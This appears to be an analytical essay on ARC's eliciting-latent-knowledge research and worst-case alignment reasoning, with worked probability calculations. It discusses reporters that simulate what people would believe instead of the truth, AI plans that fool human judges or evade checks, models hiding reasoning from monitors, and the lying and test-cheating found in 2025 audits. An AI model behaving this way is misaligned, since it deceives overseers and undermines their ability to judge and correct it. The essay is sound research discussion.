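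The groups overlap, because a reporter that meets the objective in an unintended way usually also has to need less computation than an honest one. Two honourable-mention ideas show this. One rewarded reporters whose answers varied more with the predictor's state, and the other penalized reporters from which a second model could easily learn to predict human behaviour. The Alignment Research Center countered the first with a reporter that varies its answers at random among the stories a person would find believable, and the second with a human simulator whose workings are scrambled. Both counterexamples work only if simulating a person takes so much less computation than translating that the bad reporter still needs less after the extra step.

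Much of the record therefore depends on whether translation stays simpler and faster than the dishonest alternative as the predictor grows. If a builder could show that it always does, the counterexamples to the complexity penalty and to several of the contest entries would all fail. If translation can instead become more complex and slower without limit, any new proposal that relies on honesty being the simpler or faster option will fail for the same reason as the old ones.

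## Is it reasonable to reject a proposal for one counterexample?

One counterexample shows that a proposal isn't a worst-case solution. It is much weaker evidence that the proposal would fail in practice, because the breaker doesn't have to show that the failure is likely. Whether researchers should still reject the proposal depends on why they wanted a worst-case solution. They have given several reasons, and some justify rejection much better than others.

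### Why assume the worst?

In December 2021 Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, noticed that he had been confusing two arguments for worst-case reasoning. He separated them in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021) and added several more. Each calls for a different answer when someone objects that a failure story is far-fetched:

| Reason to assume the worst | Answer to "that's far-fetched" |
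|---|---|
| An opponent is optimizing against the developers | The action is rare, but the opponent will look for it |
| Most of the available options are bad | The failure isn't rare, so the argument should be about how common it is |
| A general solution avoids assumptions that may turn out false | The case is unlikely, but a method that handles it will also handle easier ones |
| Effort makes the most difference in bad situations | The case is unlikely, but it is where work has the most leverage |
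| Many unlikely failures add up | This one probably won't happen, but it's worth removing all of them |

Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, suggested a further reason, which is that people tend to be too optimistic about their plans.

The argument about leverage rests on a simple model in which the chance of success is a logistic (S-shaped) function of how far alignment progress exceeds the difficulty of the problem. If *p* is the chance of disaster, a small amount of extra progress lowers it in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*). That product is 0.25 when *p* is 50% and about 0.01 when *p* is 1% or 99%, so the same work reduces the chance of disaster roughly 25 times as much at 50%. The model therefore implies that someone who thinks disaster unlikely should prepare for a world that is worse than expected, but also that a pessimist should work on worlds that are better than expected. It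 also leaves out how many people already work on each possibility, as a commenter on *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* pointed out.

Shlegeris illustrates how unlikely failures can add up with the example of a terrorist who joins the people labelling an AI system's training data and poisons the data. He doesn't find this very likely, but he thinks there are probably 100 scenarios about as plausible. If each had an independent 0.5% chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be about 39%.

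Mary Phuong, another researcher, proposed reducing the list to two questions: when should people believe things will go badly, and when should they focus on the possibility that they will? The builder-breaker method mostly addresses the second. In *My research methodology*, Christiano says he wants algorithms with a good chance of working even if nobody knows what future AI will look like. This is the argument from generality, which Shlegeris compares to a cryptographer's assumption that someone reads every message. A researcher can accept this argument and still think a particular counterexample will never occur.

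### Rare failures under optimization

The argument from optimization makes a claim about what will actually happen. Suppose that one plan in a million would fool the people who judge it. A system that proposes a single random plan will almost never hit on it. A system that examines *N* random plans will come across at least one with probability

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^*N*

which is about 1% for 10,000 plans and 99.995% for 10 million. If a plan that fools people also looks better to them than any honest plan, the system will choose it. It is then no comfort that nearly all possible plans are harmless. Shlegeris makes the same point about ten smart people who check an unaligned AI's proposed actions for hidden tricks. The AI will probably find one that they miss, so blocking some of its strategies but not all of them achieves little.

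He doesn't extend this argument to training. Gradient descent searches for a model with low error, not for a dangerous one. If half the models it might find were aligned, the developers would have a 50% chance of getting an aligned model. A dangerous model therefore adds little risk if training almost never produces it. An unaligned AI, however, may pick a dangerous plan even if a random search would almost never produce that plan.

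Eliciting latent knowledge involves both kinds of selection. The SmartVault's AI searches for plans whose forecast looks good, so if its reporter is a human simulator, the search will tend to find plans that fool people. But training determines whether the reporter is a human simulator, and most of the breaker's counterexamples concern that step. The optimization argument doesn't make a strangely organized predictor or a carefully scrambled reporter any more likely. The important exception is a bad reporter that scores better than the honest one because it copies labelling mistakes or incurs a smaller penalty. Training will favour that reporter even though nothing is trying to deceive anyone.

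Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, questions whether developers need to build systems that search for the plan a judge would rate highest. In *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading* (2022), he agrees that such a system will exploit any flaw in the rating. He illustrates the alternative with a mother who wants her son to take school seriously. If she makes him care about how she would rate his behaviour, she needs a way of rating it that he can't trick with any plan he can imagine. If she makes him care about working hard instead, he has no reason to trick himself into thinking he is working, because he would then work less.

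Turner concludes that an agent's values can be imperfect without being fatal. A person who values candy has thousands of small habits and associations that pull towards it, and still values candy after losing a few. These values also direct the person's search for plans, so the person isn't searching for plans that exploit flaws in the values.

This would remove the main danger in the SmartVault, but it requires a way to give an AI the right values. Turner suggests rewarding a pretrained model when it collects diamonds, and acknowledges that this approach leaves open questions. He also thinks a superintelligent agent with the wrong primary values would be deadly. The difficulty therefore moves from rating plans to training, where the probability of failure matters more than its possibility. Christiano and colleagues had considered avoiding systems that choose plans for their predicted results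 even when people can't understand the plans, but worried that such systems might work so well that someone would build them anyway.

### Sudden failure as models improve

Christiano and colleagues justify the strict standard mainly by arguing that a method that works on human-level AI may stop working soon afterwards. A method that depends on people outsmarting an AI could fail very quickly once the AI surpasses them in important areas. Researchers might get no clear warning until the danger was close, and rapid progress would leave them little time to find a replacement. A method that works on models of any scale would avoid this problem.

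In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, argues that researchers can aim for something much easier than aligning superintelligence directly. They need a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust to do it well. They could check its work because alignment research is their own field, and the model could then work on aligning superintelligence. Leike expects models to reach this point through many small improvements, which would let developers adjust their safeguards along the way.

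Leike's evidence comes from 2025. Early that year he was nervous because models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning were lying and cheating on tests. Anthropic measured the problem with automated audits, in which one AI system tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the result. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September, was much more aligned than the Claude models released in May, and Claude Opus 4.5 was better still in November. After Anthropic added training data aimed at "agentic misalignment", that problem fell to essentially zero and stayed there. Leike calls the audits very imperfect, but their results were consistent with other tests and users' impressions.

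These results are good evidence that developers can fix failures they can see, but they provide little evidence about the failure that Christiano and colleagues fear, and Leike doesn't claim otherwise. He describes the work so far as alignment "on easy mode" because people could still read and understand what the models produced. He writes that a lot of current approaches won't work the same way once people no longer understand a model's actions on many tasks. He also reports little progress in 2025 on overseeing hard tasks whose results are difficult to judge, and warns that automated research may speed up AI progress and leave less time. He largely shares the worry about methods breaking down, but disagrees about whether people have to solve that problem themselves in advance.

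Jacob Pfau doubted that automated researchers could be trusted with the research. In a comment he posted on both Leike's essay and *Scalable oversight at Resolution*, he argued that science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes. If one model or a few similar ones do most of the research, they may all make the same mistake and nobody will catch it. Checking only the difficult judgements won't help much, because even writing code or choosing what to plot involves dozens of them.

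There is little agreement about how far the progress reaches. In the 2025 essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic says he considers most current language models pretty well aligned. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, disagrees that current alignment is good enough to let AI take over the research. But in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) he also rejects the idea that "all alignment is missing is one clever idea". He expects the answer to come from repeated experiments, with more computing power going into honesty, monitoring and similar goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about superintelligent AI, still fears that there isn't enough time, according to Transformer's 2026 article *No, alignment isn’t solved*.

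Some researchers have good reason to look for methods that don't depend on human understanding, because other methods might fail suddenly. But a method that works up to human level is still worth keeping, since it might help produce the trusted researcher in Leike's plan. Christiano and colleagues also see the two efforts as compatible. They argue that doing some of the research early shows whether it is feasible and makes it easier to delegate to AI systems with uneven abilities.

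### Quick tests on paper

Christiano and colleagues also claim that the game is fast. They can test many training strategies on paper in the time it would take to implement one, and can study problems that models at the time were too weak to show. Christiano notes that it's often easier to think of one way an algorithm could fail than to work out how it behaves in practice.

This standard makes it quick to reject a proposal, but not to establish that one works. Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, objected in the comments on *My research methodology* that a solution has to survive every plausible failure story, so thinking of individual stories isn't enough. Christiano answered that researchers can work quickly until failure stories become hard to find, and that they were still a long way from that point.

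A quick test is also only useful if its results are reliable. Rohin Shah objected that the breaker can always claim the designers overlooked some circumstance, which is a reason to doubt the test's reliability. He thought the objection would hold even for designers with AI assistants, because they too have limited foresight. He added that human thinking has the same weakness, since people have to learn new ways of reasoning when something like COVID-19 arrives. Christiano agreed that deciding when a story is detailed enough takes discretion.

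Early in Christiano's own work on iterated amplification, people raised an apparently hard case, which was getting good translations with help from people who know only one of the two languages. Shah asked him why this hadn't been enough to send him looking for another algorithm. Christiano recalled discussing the example in about 2016, and said he had some story of how amplification could fail by the time he finished an early write-up of it. Yet until mid-2017 he thought something like it might work without too many big changes. By early 2018 he had decided it needed more fundamental additions. He told Shah there was no clean line between making big changes to an algorithm and replacing it with a new one.

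In practice, even Christiano didn't abandon an approach as soon as he could describe a failure. That seems sensible, but it makes a count of defeated proposals hard to interpret, because an idea that was revised several times might be counted as one proposal or as several defeated ones.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that people have a good record of evaluating ordinary empirical science, but that evaluating conceptual research depends more on humans thinking about it, which he considers a comparatively weak check. Christiano and colleagues share some of this concern about theoretical work. They guard against vague arguments by insisting on counterexamples that they could make precise, but if the builder and breaker share a mistaken assumption about neural networks, both could still be wrong even when their arguments are precise.

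### Toy cases

The Bayes nets and simulated atoms in the failure stories are far simpler than anything inside a real network. Christiano defends them by arguing that powerful models will probably take some steps that resemble logical deduction or Bayesian updating, even if they also do much else. He doubts that a method that fails on simple thinking will work on complex thinking, because he hasn't seen one that succeeds by exploiting complexity. A bigger, messier model is more likely to have some neurons that are easy to understand, but it's less likely that all of them are.

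Shimi worried that a solution would work on toy cases and then fail on practical ones. Christiano conceded that even if an algorithm passed every toy case, it would be unclear how close it was to working, but he suspected that it would have the right basic shape. Judging the failures, however, requires knowing whether a method that fails on a toy case would also fail on a real system.

Researchers have long discussed how to design an AI that makes as many diamonds as possible. One simplified version of the problem assumes an agent with unlimited computing power that doesn't think about its own thinking. Turner believes these assumptions may make the problem unsolvable, because they rule out an agent that notices and avoids plans that would corrupt its judgement. If he is right, a toy problem can be harder than the real one, and failing to solve it would be weak evidence about real systems.

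The comments on *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* include a broader version of this worry. One commenter, apparently the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, expected most worst-case assumptions to make the alignment problem impossible. He cited the no-free-lunch theorem, which implies that no learning method can do well on every possible problem, and expected many assumptions based on experiments to hold all the way to artificial general intelligence. Another commenter replied that this depends on the goal. No method can guarantee accurate predictions in the worst case, but a method can guarantee that it won't do much worse than the best of a fixed set of strategies. The commenter suggested that stopping a robot from deliberately murdering its owner might be a similarly limited goal, but added that nobody yet knew whether it was feasible. The reply is close to Christiano's reason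 for concentrating on egregious misalignment.

Some people in that discussion found worst cases much easier to reason about than realistic ones, while others found them harder to deal with. Both can be right. Write *f*(θ, *x*) for how well method θ performs in case *x*, so that

min_*x* *f*(θ, *x*) ≤ E_*x*[*f*(θ, *x*)]

where the left side is its worst performance and the right side its average. An analyst of the worst case can ignore everything except the single most damaging *x*, which simplifies the work. But a method whose worst performance is acceptable must also have an acceptable average, and the reverse doesn't hold, so the worst-case standard is harder to meet. A toy case can therefore make research faster while also rejecting methods that would be good enough.

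### Good enough in practice

The commenter on *My research methodology* who designs agents with safety interlocks, apparently Koen Holtman, would accept less than a worst-case guarantee. He aims to reduce the risk to a low residual level, and would then support the assumption that it is low with simulations and real-life experiments on trained models.

Experiments can support such an estimate. If an interlock works in 3,000 independent trials without a failure, a standard statistical rule gives 95% confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 trials. But the estimate applies only to situations like those in the trials. A much more capable agent might face different situations, or look for one in which the interlock fails. Holtman's approach is therefore most convincing where nothing is searching for the remaining failures.

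Christiano describes Geoffrey Irving, who helped develop debate, as also having a less demanding aim. When the two discussed the weaknesses of iterated amplification, Irving was less worried, partly because he wanted something good enough to work in practice. Christiano called this the more typical perspective and didn't want the whole field to adopt his own. He put the chance of finding a strategy with no plausible failure story at 25–50%, and thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and only empirical work would matter. He therefore wanted theoretical and applied research to proceed in parallel.

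Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, have had a similar argument about how complete an answer has to be. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues say their team at Google DeepMind has moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks. It now works on problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well, and measures progress on test tasks that stand in for the real goal. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in July 2025, summarized Nanda's hope as picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time, which should help people "muddle through" with other techniques to fill the gaps.

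A breaker would build a counterexample from the concepts that such a tool misses. Whether that is a fair test depends on whether the model can exploit those gaps. If the gaps are accidental, detecting most of what a model is thinking is a large gain. But if the model can learn which thoughts go undetected, it may use them to conceal its reasoning, and the tool's high average detection rate becomes misleading.

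One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected to choosing research by its expected route to practical benefits. The commenter argued that this route is nearly impossible to identify in advance for the most important breakthroughs. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, especially before they had the theories. This is a fair defence of ambitious theory without an immediate use. It doesn't show that theorists should reject every idea with a counterexample, since an idea that fails in some cases can also lead to a breakthrough.

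### The criticism that Christiano is too optimistic

In a comment on Christiano's essay, Yudkowsky objected that egregious misalignment is the default, and he found it bizarre that the original text called it "an extreme and somewhat strange failure mode". He imagined a newcomer at DeepMind wrongly concluding from the essay that a model trained to please human raters would be safe unless someone added special code to make it dangerous. He wrote that avoiding the failure was an unsolved research problem, and that nobody could describe concretely how code that avoided it would work.

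Another commenter compared the situation to building bridges. Most conceivable bridges would fall down at once, but real bridges rarely do, because engineers don't choose designs at random. Someone replied that this comparison depends on someone being able to sketch a bridge that stays up, and that nobody could do the equivalent for AI.

Christiano changed the wording, but he didn't accept that trying to build a useful AI will lead to the same outcome as having an AI optimize for almost anything. He was more hopeful than Yudkowsky about new alignment techniques, but most of their disagreement about the danger came from his view that "winging it" was much more likely to work until early AI systems had completely changed the situation.

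If Yudkowsky is right, most of the options are bad and a counterexample describes roughly what developers should expect, so rejecting a proposal because of one would be ordinary caution. A failure story alone can't show whether he is right, because a coherent story can be told about a common failure or a very rare one. Showing that requires separate evidence about what training usually produces, and neither Yudkowsky's comments nor Christiano's reply provides much.

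### Weighing a counterexample by its probability

Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, adapted the game to account for probability in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* (2022). The builder argues that a plan will probably work and states the assumptions behind that claim, while the breaker still looks for counterexamples. If the builder thinks a counterexample is improbable, they have to add an explicit assumption that would make it improbable, which both players can then examine.

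Suppose the builder's plan relies on at least one coin coming up heads, and the breaker points out that all the coins might come up tails. With ten coins, the chance of that is 1 in 1,024, which may be too high if the result would be a catastrophe. With a billion coins, the chance is so small that the builder can ignore it. The worst-case rule would reject both plans.

An unlikely counterexample can also matter if it is easy to see how the breaker could produce many others like it, because together they may be too likely to dismiss. Demski puts the human simulator in a very common class of counterexamples, where feedback consistent with what developers want to teach is also consistent with a model that predicts the feedback process itself. He adds that readers often mistake a breaker's warning for a prediction. Researchers who point out that an AI might learn to manipulate its reward signal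 needn't believe that it will; they mean that the reward signal alone can't rule it out.

Turner objected in the comments that the game leads researchers to assume one speculative danger after another, until they are exploring a small and contorted part of the possible solutions. For example, a builder might propose rewarding a pretrained model for approaching diamonds, and the breaker might reply that the model could learn to care about the reward process instead. Researchers then tend to conclude that basic reinforcement learning won't work, when they could run experiments to find out which training conditions would produce that result.

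Demski replied that the builder is free to make this argument, and can test an assumption as the next move in the game. In his view, researchers who treat every counterexample as decisive are playing it badly. Turner accepted that he was criticizing the game as he remembered people playing it. They still disagreed about the diamond example. Turner expected training to favour models that don't represent the training process, because they are simpler. Demski said that a measure of simplicity that reliably favoured such models would basically solve his worry about deceptive models, but that nobody had made the argument work.

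Demski's version gives a more informative result for one of the defeats in Christiano and colleagues' report, that of the proposal to have AI assistants teach the human operator. The breaker's story needs three things to happen:

- *A*: the predictor knows something useful for tampering that the assistants can't teach within the computing budget.
- *B*: training produces a reporter that simulates a well-informed human instead of the direct translator.
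- *C*: the SmartVault's AI finds a plan that uses the missing knowledge to fool people.

The probability of this failure is

P(*A*) × P(*B* | *A*) × P(*C* | *A*, *B*)

The builder can't easily dismiss *A*, because it's easy to imagine examples like the successor to AlphaFold in other sciences. A powerful search for good-looking plans makes *C* likely too. That leaves *B*, for which the report gives no probability.

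With invented values of 70% for *A*, 50% for *B* and 90% for *C*, the plan fails in this way about 32% of the time, which is unacceptable. If the builder adds a penalty that lowers *B* to 5%, the figure drops to about 3%. The breaker wins both times under the worst-case rule, even though the second plan is ten times less likely to fail this way. To get the risk below 1%, the builder would need to bring *B* below about 1.6%.

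Demski would probably not be satisfied with 3% either. He thinks AI safety needs very rigorous arguments because humanity may get only one chance, and he warns that putting numbers on safety can easily produce nonsense. The calculation is mainly useful for showing that the builder should work on *B*. Experiments with trained reporters could help estimate *B*, but Demski is wary of relying on them, which he compares to guessing what lies beyond the next hill by looking only at the ground on this side.

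## How far should worst-case failure lower the odds of a practical solution?

"Nobody will ever get a model to report what it knows" could mean any of four claims, and whether a long run of defeated proposals is evidence for it depends on which one is meant. As before, *G*(*p*, *w*) means that proposal *p* gives an aligned and competitive system in world *w*, where *w* ranges over the plausible worlds. *C* is a class of proposals, and *w*₀ is the actual world, with the systems people really build.

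| Claim | In symbols |
|---|---|
| This proposal fails in some world | ∃*w* ¬*G*(*p*, *w*) |
| Every proposal in this class fails in some world | ∀*p* ∈ *C* ∃*w* ¬*G*(*p*, *w*) |
| No worst-case solution exists | ∀*p* ∃*w* ¬*G*(*p*, *w*) |
| No practical solution exists | ∀*p* ¬*G*(*p*, *w*₀) |

"Practical" here means empirically adequate. Each claim is stronger than the one above it and doesn't follow from it. For example, the task in the number puzzle from program synthesis was to find a *c* such that *c* × *x* = *x* + *x* for every *x*. The value *c* = 0 fails, but that doesn't show whether other even numbers fail. Every odd number also fails, which rules out a whole class, but *c* = 2 solves the puzzle.

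If the right-hand side is instead *x*², no single *c* works for every *x*, because the two sides agree only when *x* is 0 or equal to *c*. But if *x* is always 3, then *c* = 3 works. Likewise, there is no worst-case solution if every proposal fails in some possible world, which can be a different world for each proposal. A practical solution can still exist unless all the proposals fail in the same world, the real one.

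But someone has to know that *x* is 3. In alignment, this means knowing what neural networks learn, how they generalize, and how that changes as they grow. In *My research methodology*, Christiano observes that most possible techniques for avoiding egregious misalignment depend on such detailed facts, and he was looking for one that doesn't. If there isn't one, a practical solution can still exist, but people will need experiments to establish the facts it relies on.

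ARC's counterexamples support the claim about individual proposals and, in places, the claim about classes, but by 2021 its researchers were no longer sure there was a fundamental difficulty rather than many technical difficulties with particular approaches. Christiano and colleagues had at first thought the core of the problem was finding any training objective that favors the direct translator over the human simulator. By the time they published, several of their techniques seemed to handle the simplest version of that problem.

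### A calculation with invented numbers

Defeats can still make a stronger claim more likely without proving it. Let *S* mean "a worst-case solution exists" and *E* mean "a practical solution exists". The probabilities below are illustrative.

Suppose *S* has a probability of 0.5. If *S* is true, so is *E*, because a method that works whatever training produces will also work on what training does produce. If *S* is false, suppose *E* still has a probability of 0.6. Then

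P(*E*) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8

Researchers now search for a worst-case solution for years and fail. Suppose that this failure is half as likely if a worst-case solution exists as it is if none does. The odds on *S* go from 1:1 to 1:2, so its probability drops to 0.33, and

P(*E*) = 0.33 × 1 + 0.67 × 0.6 = 0.73

The worst-case solution has lost 17 percentage points and the practical one only 7. To see why, write *s* for the probability of *S* and *q* for the probability of *E* when *S* is false. Then P(*E*) = *s* + (1 − *s*)*q*, which rearranges to *q* + (1 − *q*)*s*. Any change in *s* therefore reaches *E* multiplied by 1 − *q*:

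ΔP(*E*) = (1 − *q*) × Δ*s*

With *q* = 0.6, the probability of a practical solution falls by 0.4 times as much as the probability of a worst-case solution. Even a proof that no worst-case solution exists would lower the probability of a practical solution only to 0.6.

The value of *q* matters more than the amount of failure. This table starts from *s* = 0.5 throughout and shows the probability of a practical solution:

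| *q* | Before the search | Failure half as likely if *S* | Failure a tenth as likely if *S* | Proof that *S* is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.20 |

People who think practical methods will probably work anyway can mostly ignore the defeats of worst-case proposals, but those who think only a worst-case solution could work should take them very seriously.

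People seem to have two main reasons for choosing a high *q*, based on how Christiano and colleagues describe the optimists they had talked to. Some expect eliciting latent knowledge to be easy in practice, even for arbitrarily intelligent systems, perhaps because the baseline will work and ontology mismatch will never come up. Others expect trouble with superintelligent systems but hope, much as Leike does, that weaker AI can help solve alignment first. Either view could be right even if no worst-case solution exists. Anyone who agrees with Yudkowsky that egregious misalignment is the default would probably choose a much lower *q*.

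The search may also improve the practical odds even when it fails. Christiano and colleagues expected it to show developers what to measure, give them alternative training strategies to try if existing ones broke down, and clarify how far to trust methods like debate. These benefits affect whether anyone finds a solution, but not whether one exists. If *E* instead means that developers end up with a practical solution, and what they learn from the search raises *q* from 0.6 to 0.7, then P(*E*) after the failure is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.33 = 0.8, the same as its starting value.

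### When the counterexamples look realistic

So far the failures have affected *E* only by making *S* less likely, which leaves out the content of the counterexamples. If a breaker's story describes something that real training would probably produce, it is direct evidence about practice.

Suppose people examine the counterexamples and find them realistic. Assume the chance of this finding is 0.3 if a practical solution exists and 0.9 if it doesn't, whether or not there is a worst-case solution. After the failed search, the odds on *E* were 0.73 to 0.27, or 2.75 to 1. The new evidence divides those odds by three, to 0.92 to 1, which lowers the probability of a practical solution from 0.73 to 0.48.

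But the counterexamples might look far-fetched. On the same assumptions, this has a probability of 0.7 if a practical solution exists and 0.1 if it doesn't, so seeing them multiplies the odds of a practical solution by seven and raises its probability to 0.95, higher than before anyone started searching. The kind of counterexample that defeated the proposals can therefore change the estimate much more than the fact that they were defeated.

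The counterexamples vary in plausibility. They don't depend on the Bayes net, since Christiano and colleagues tried several other simple test cases and found that similar counterexamples applied to all of them. The basic human simulator requires little more than people who can be fooled and a training set with no examples of them being fooled. But Christiano says he included the story about a model that simulates atoms partly to show how far he was willing to stretch "plausible". ARC found counterexamples to some contest entries only by adding the assumption that a reporter could hide messages in unconstrained facts.

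This suggests judging each failure separately. A realistic failure story for the baseline is a good reason not to rely on it. A proposal that fails only in a contrived story may still be promising in practice, even though it counts as another failure in the worst-case record. For instance, Christiano and colleagues thought that penalizing slow reporters gave direct translation a meaningful advantage. They also saw significant promise in penalizing reporters that work with many predictors, at least in the apparently typical case where the reporter is much simpler than the predictor.

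### Proposals that fail together

A few counterexamples defeated whole families of the 197 contest entries, so the record is weaker evidence than 197 independent trials would be.

To see how much this matters, suppose that a single independent defeat is 0.9 times as likely if a worst-case solution exists as it is if none does. Starting again from *s* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.6, the result depends almost entirely on how many defeats count as independent:

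| Independent defeats | Worst-case solution exists | Practical solution exists |
|---|---|---|
| 197, one per entry | about 1 in a billion | 0.60 |
| 6, one per prize-winning family | 0.35 | 0.74 |
| 1, if a single assumption explains them all | 0.47 | 0.79 |

The top row is plainly wrong, because so many of the failures depend on the same assumption about how difficult honest translation is. The number of independent failures is probably closer to six than to one, since continuity and compression, for example, fail for somewhat different reasons.

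The Alignment Research Center was surprised by how similar the entries were, and found that most explored approaches its own researchers had already considered. The similarity could mean that the obvious ideas had run out, which would make the failure more informative. But similar entries would be expected anyway, because the entrants had all read the same report and the rules asked them to handle the same list of counterexamples. When it announced the contest, the Center said it had explored only a small fraction of a large space of strategies. The similarity is therefore better evidence about the strategies closest to those in the report than about the rest.

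### How hard people looked

A failed search is informative only if it would probably have succeeded if a solution existed. Let *a* be the chance that the search finds a worst-case solution if one exists. If none exists, the search is certain to fail, so failure is 1 − *a* times as likely when *S* is true as when it is false. The one half in the first calculation therefore assumes that researchers had an even chance of finding a solution if one existed.

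This value of *a* seems too high for the first years. Christiano noted in 2021 that very few people were taking his approach. The report on eliciting latent knowledge had three authors, and the contest ran from January to February 2022. If *a* was only 0.1, failure lowers the probability of a worst-case solution from 0.5 to 0.47 and that of a practical one from 0.80 to 0.79. Who does the searching also matters, since AI systems in 2026 solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades.

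There is a further complication, because researchers might also have discovered why the problem can't be solved. Let *b* be the chance that they find a convincing reason if no worst-case solution exists. Finding neither a solution nor such a reason then multiplies the odds on *S* by

(1 − *a*) / (1 − *b*)

If *a* and *b* are both 0.5, this equals 1, and years without either result don't change the probability of a worst-case solution. If *b* is larger than *a*, the probability goes up.

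Christiano has reasons to think *b* isn't small. In *My research methodology* he says that in theoretical computer science and mathematics, people can surprisingly often either solve a problem or get a clear picture of why nobody can. He thinks engineers, similarly, often either learn to improve a machine or come to understand the limits that stop them. He allows that worst-case alignment could be as hard as P versus NP, the question of whether every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve. But he considers such cases rare, and even there people have learned why certain kinds of proof won't work. He treats the lack of any known reason for impossibility as a modest ground for optimism.

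He also gave a reason to doubt the comparison. Worst-case alignment lacks the precise statement that most theoretical problems have, since nobody has defined exactly what makes a failure story plausible. A vague problem can stay unsolved without anyone learning why. If that is the case here, *b* is low and the failure counts against a worst-case solution after all, though *a* limits how much.

The vagueness also affects success, because a weak group of breakers could declare the problem solved too early. Whether a proposal counts as a worst-case solution depends as much on the breakers as on the builders.

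### Choosing a problem because it is easier to study

ARC chose the worst case partly for convenience. Christiano and colleagues thought that if a worst-case algorithm is possible at all, designing it might be easier than designing one that works in practice. The more ambitious goal allows quick tests on paper and leaves fewer candidates to consider.

If they were right, a capable group had a good chance of finding any worst-case solution that existed, so *a* is high and the failure is stronger evidence that none exists. With *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0, the probability of a worst-case solution falls to 0.09 and that of a practical one to 0.64. The practical probability falls further than before, but it still can't go below *q*.

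These figures leave out a second effect of failure, which is that a practical solution may take much more work to find, even if it is about as likely to exist as before. If worst-case research was the faster way to find a practical method, its failure leaves researchers with the slower way, which is to study messy systems and run experiments. That lowers tractability, meaning how much progress further work can be expected to bring.

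The failures are also less informative because a breaker picks cases that are simple and damaging, without trying to sample the systems that labs will train. The proportion of proposals that fail on such cases therefore can't be used to estimate the proportion of real systems on which a given proposal would fail. If engineers tested ten locks only against a thief with a perfect copy of the key, all ten would fail, but the engineers couldn't tell from this how often burglars get in.

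Failures in simple cases bear on practice only if something links those cases to real ones, and being convenient to study isn't enough. Christiano and colleagues offer one such link: they expect that whatever works on realistic predictors will also work on simple ones. If they're right, failure in the simple case directly lowers the odds of a practical solution, as in the calculation with realistic counterexamples.

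### The forecasts of 2021

Christiano and his colleagues made several predictions before most of the failures happened, which allows a rough check on how surprising the outcome was.

| Forecast in 2021 | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| 25–50% that researchers can find an alignment strategy with no plausible failure story | Not found; no deadline |
| About 50% that worst-case ELK is solvable (Christiano's own figure) | Undecided |
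| 25% for major progress within a year that changes the overall picture (also Christiano's) | No solution; partly a matter of judgement |
| Optimism about significant progress, by the end of 2022, towards a solution or a clear sense of the difficulty | No solution and no general account of why there can't be one |

The two long-range forecasts are still unresolved. In June 2026, Michael Winer still called ARC's plan for aligning a powerful AI a "hoped-for pipeline" in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*. The 50% forecast had no deadline, so the delay can't refute it, but five years without a strategy is mild evidence that it was too high.

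Missing the one-year target isn't very damaging either. Christiano put the chance of major progress at 25%, so he already thought it was 75% likely not to come. A hypothetical sceptic who put the chance at 5% would have thought that 95% likely. If major progress didn't come, the result favours the sceptic by a factor of only about 1.3 (0.95/0.75).

The outcome least matches the hope that the research would give a clear sense of the difficulty. In *My research methodology*, Christiano expected that if he failed to find a strategy, he would probably identify some "hard cases", simple situations in which egregious misalignment feels inevitable. The closest thing to a hard case is the list of nine features in ARC's prize rules. But the list describes what had defeated existing strategies, and doesn't show that every strategy must fail when all nine features are present.

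Christiano based his estimate of about 50% on what he called a soup of optimistic intuitions, and thought it would be crazy to be confident on that basis. One intuition was that his own understanding had improved a great deal over ten years. Another was that alignment might resemble modern machine learning, which relies on simple algorithms that look good on paper and keep working at scale. The lack of a solution weakens both intuitions somewhat, since they suggested that progress would continue.

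Worst-case failures have not made Paul Christiano give up on practical methods. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he puts the chance that existing methods break down before broadly superhuman AI at 20–30%, though he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, according to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*.

### Attempts to prove it impossible

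The most direct attempt at an impossibility proof came two months after the report. *Implications of automated ontology identification* (2022) considers a procedure that takes a predictor and a limited set of easy, correctly labelled cases and produces a reporter. The reporter is guaranteed never to answer "yes" when the truth is "no", and to correctly answer "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set.

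The paper then applies the procedure repeatedly. The first reporter settles a new case, which joins the easy set, and the procedure uses the larger set to produce a better reporter. The paper argues that, in the limit, a small and narrow dataset would yield an oracle that can answer the question in every case.

They found this hard to believe, because some answers seem to depend on what people value. Suppose a robot surgeon turns a pet dog into its own mirror image, down to the molecules. Its organs all work, but it starves because it can't digest any food on Earth. An owner who asks whether the dog is healthy wants the answer "no". Yet mirroring the diamond in the vault would be harmless, and so would turning the dog around. They asked how a reporter could learn which changes matter from a few easy examples that never mention such changes.

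This argument isn't a proof. One commenter on *Implications of automated ontology identification* showed that the repetition needn't lead to an oracle. If the easy set contains only short essays, and each round adds essays with one more blank space at the end, the reporter improves forever but only learns to ignore trailing blanks. The researchers agreed that they might need a stronger guarantee, such as solving a fixed share of the remaining cases each round. Others objected that repetition can't extract more information than the original examples contain, and that a reporter could leave ambiguous cases like the dog unanswered and still protect the diamond. The researchers still suspected that the guarantees were impossible to meet, but "came up short of a formal impossibility result".

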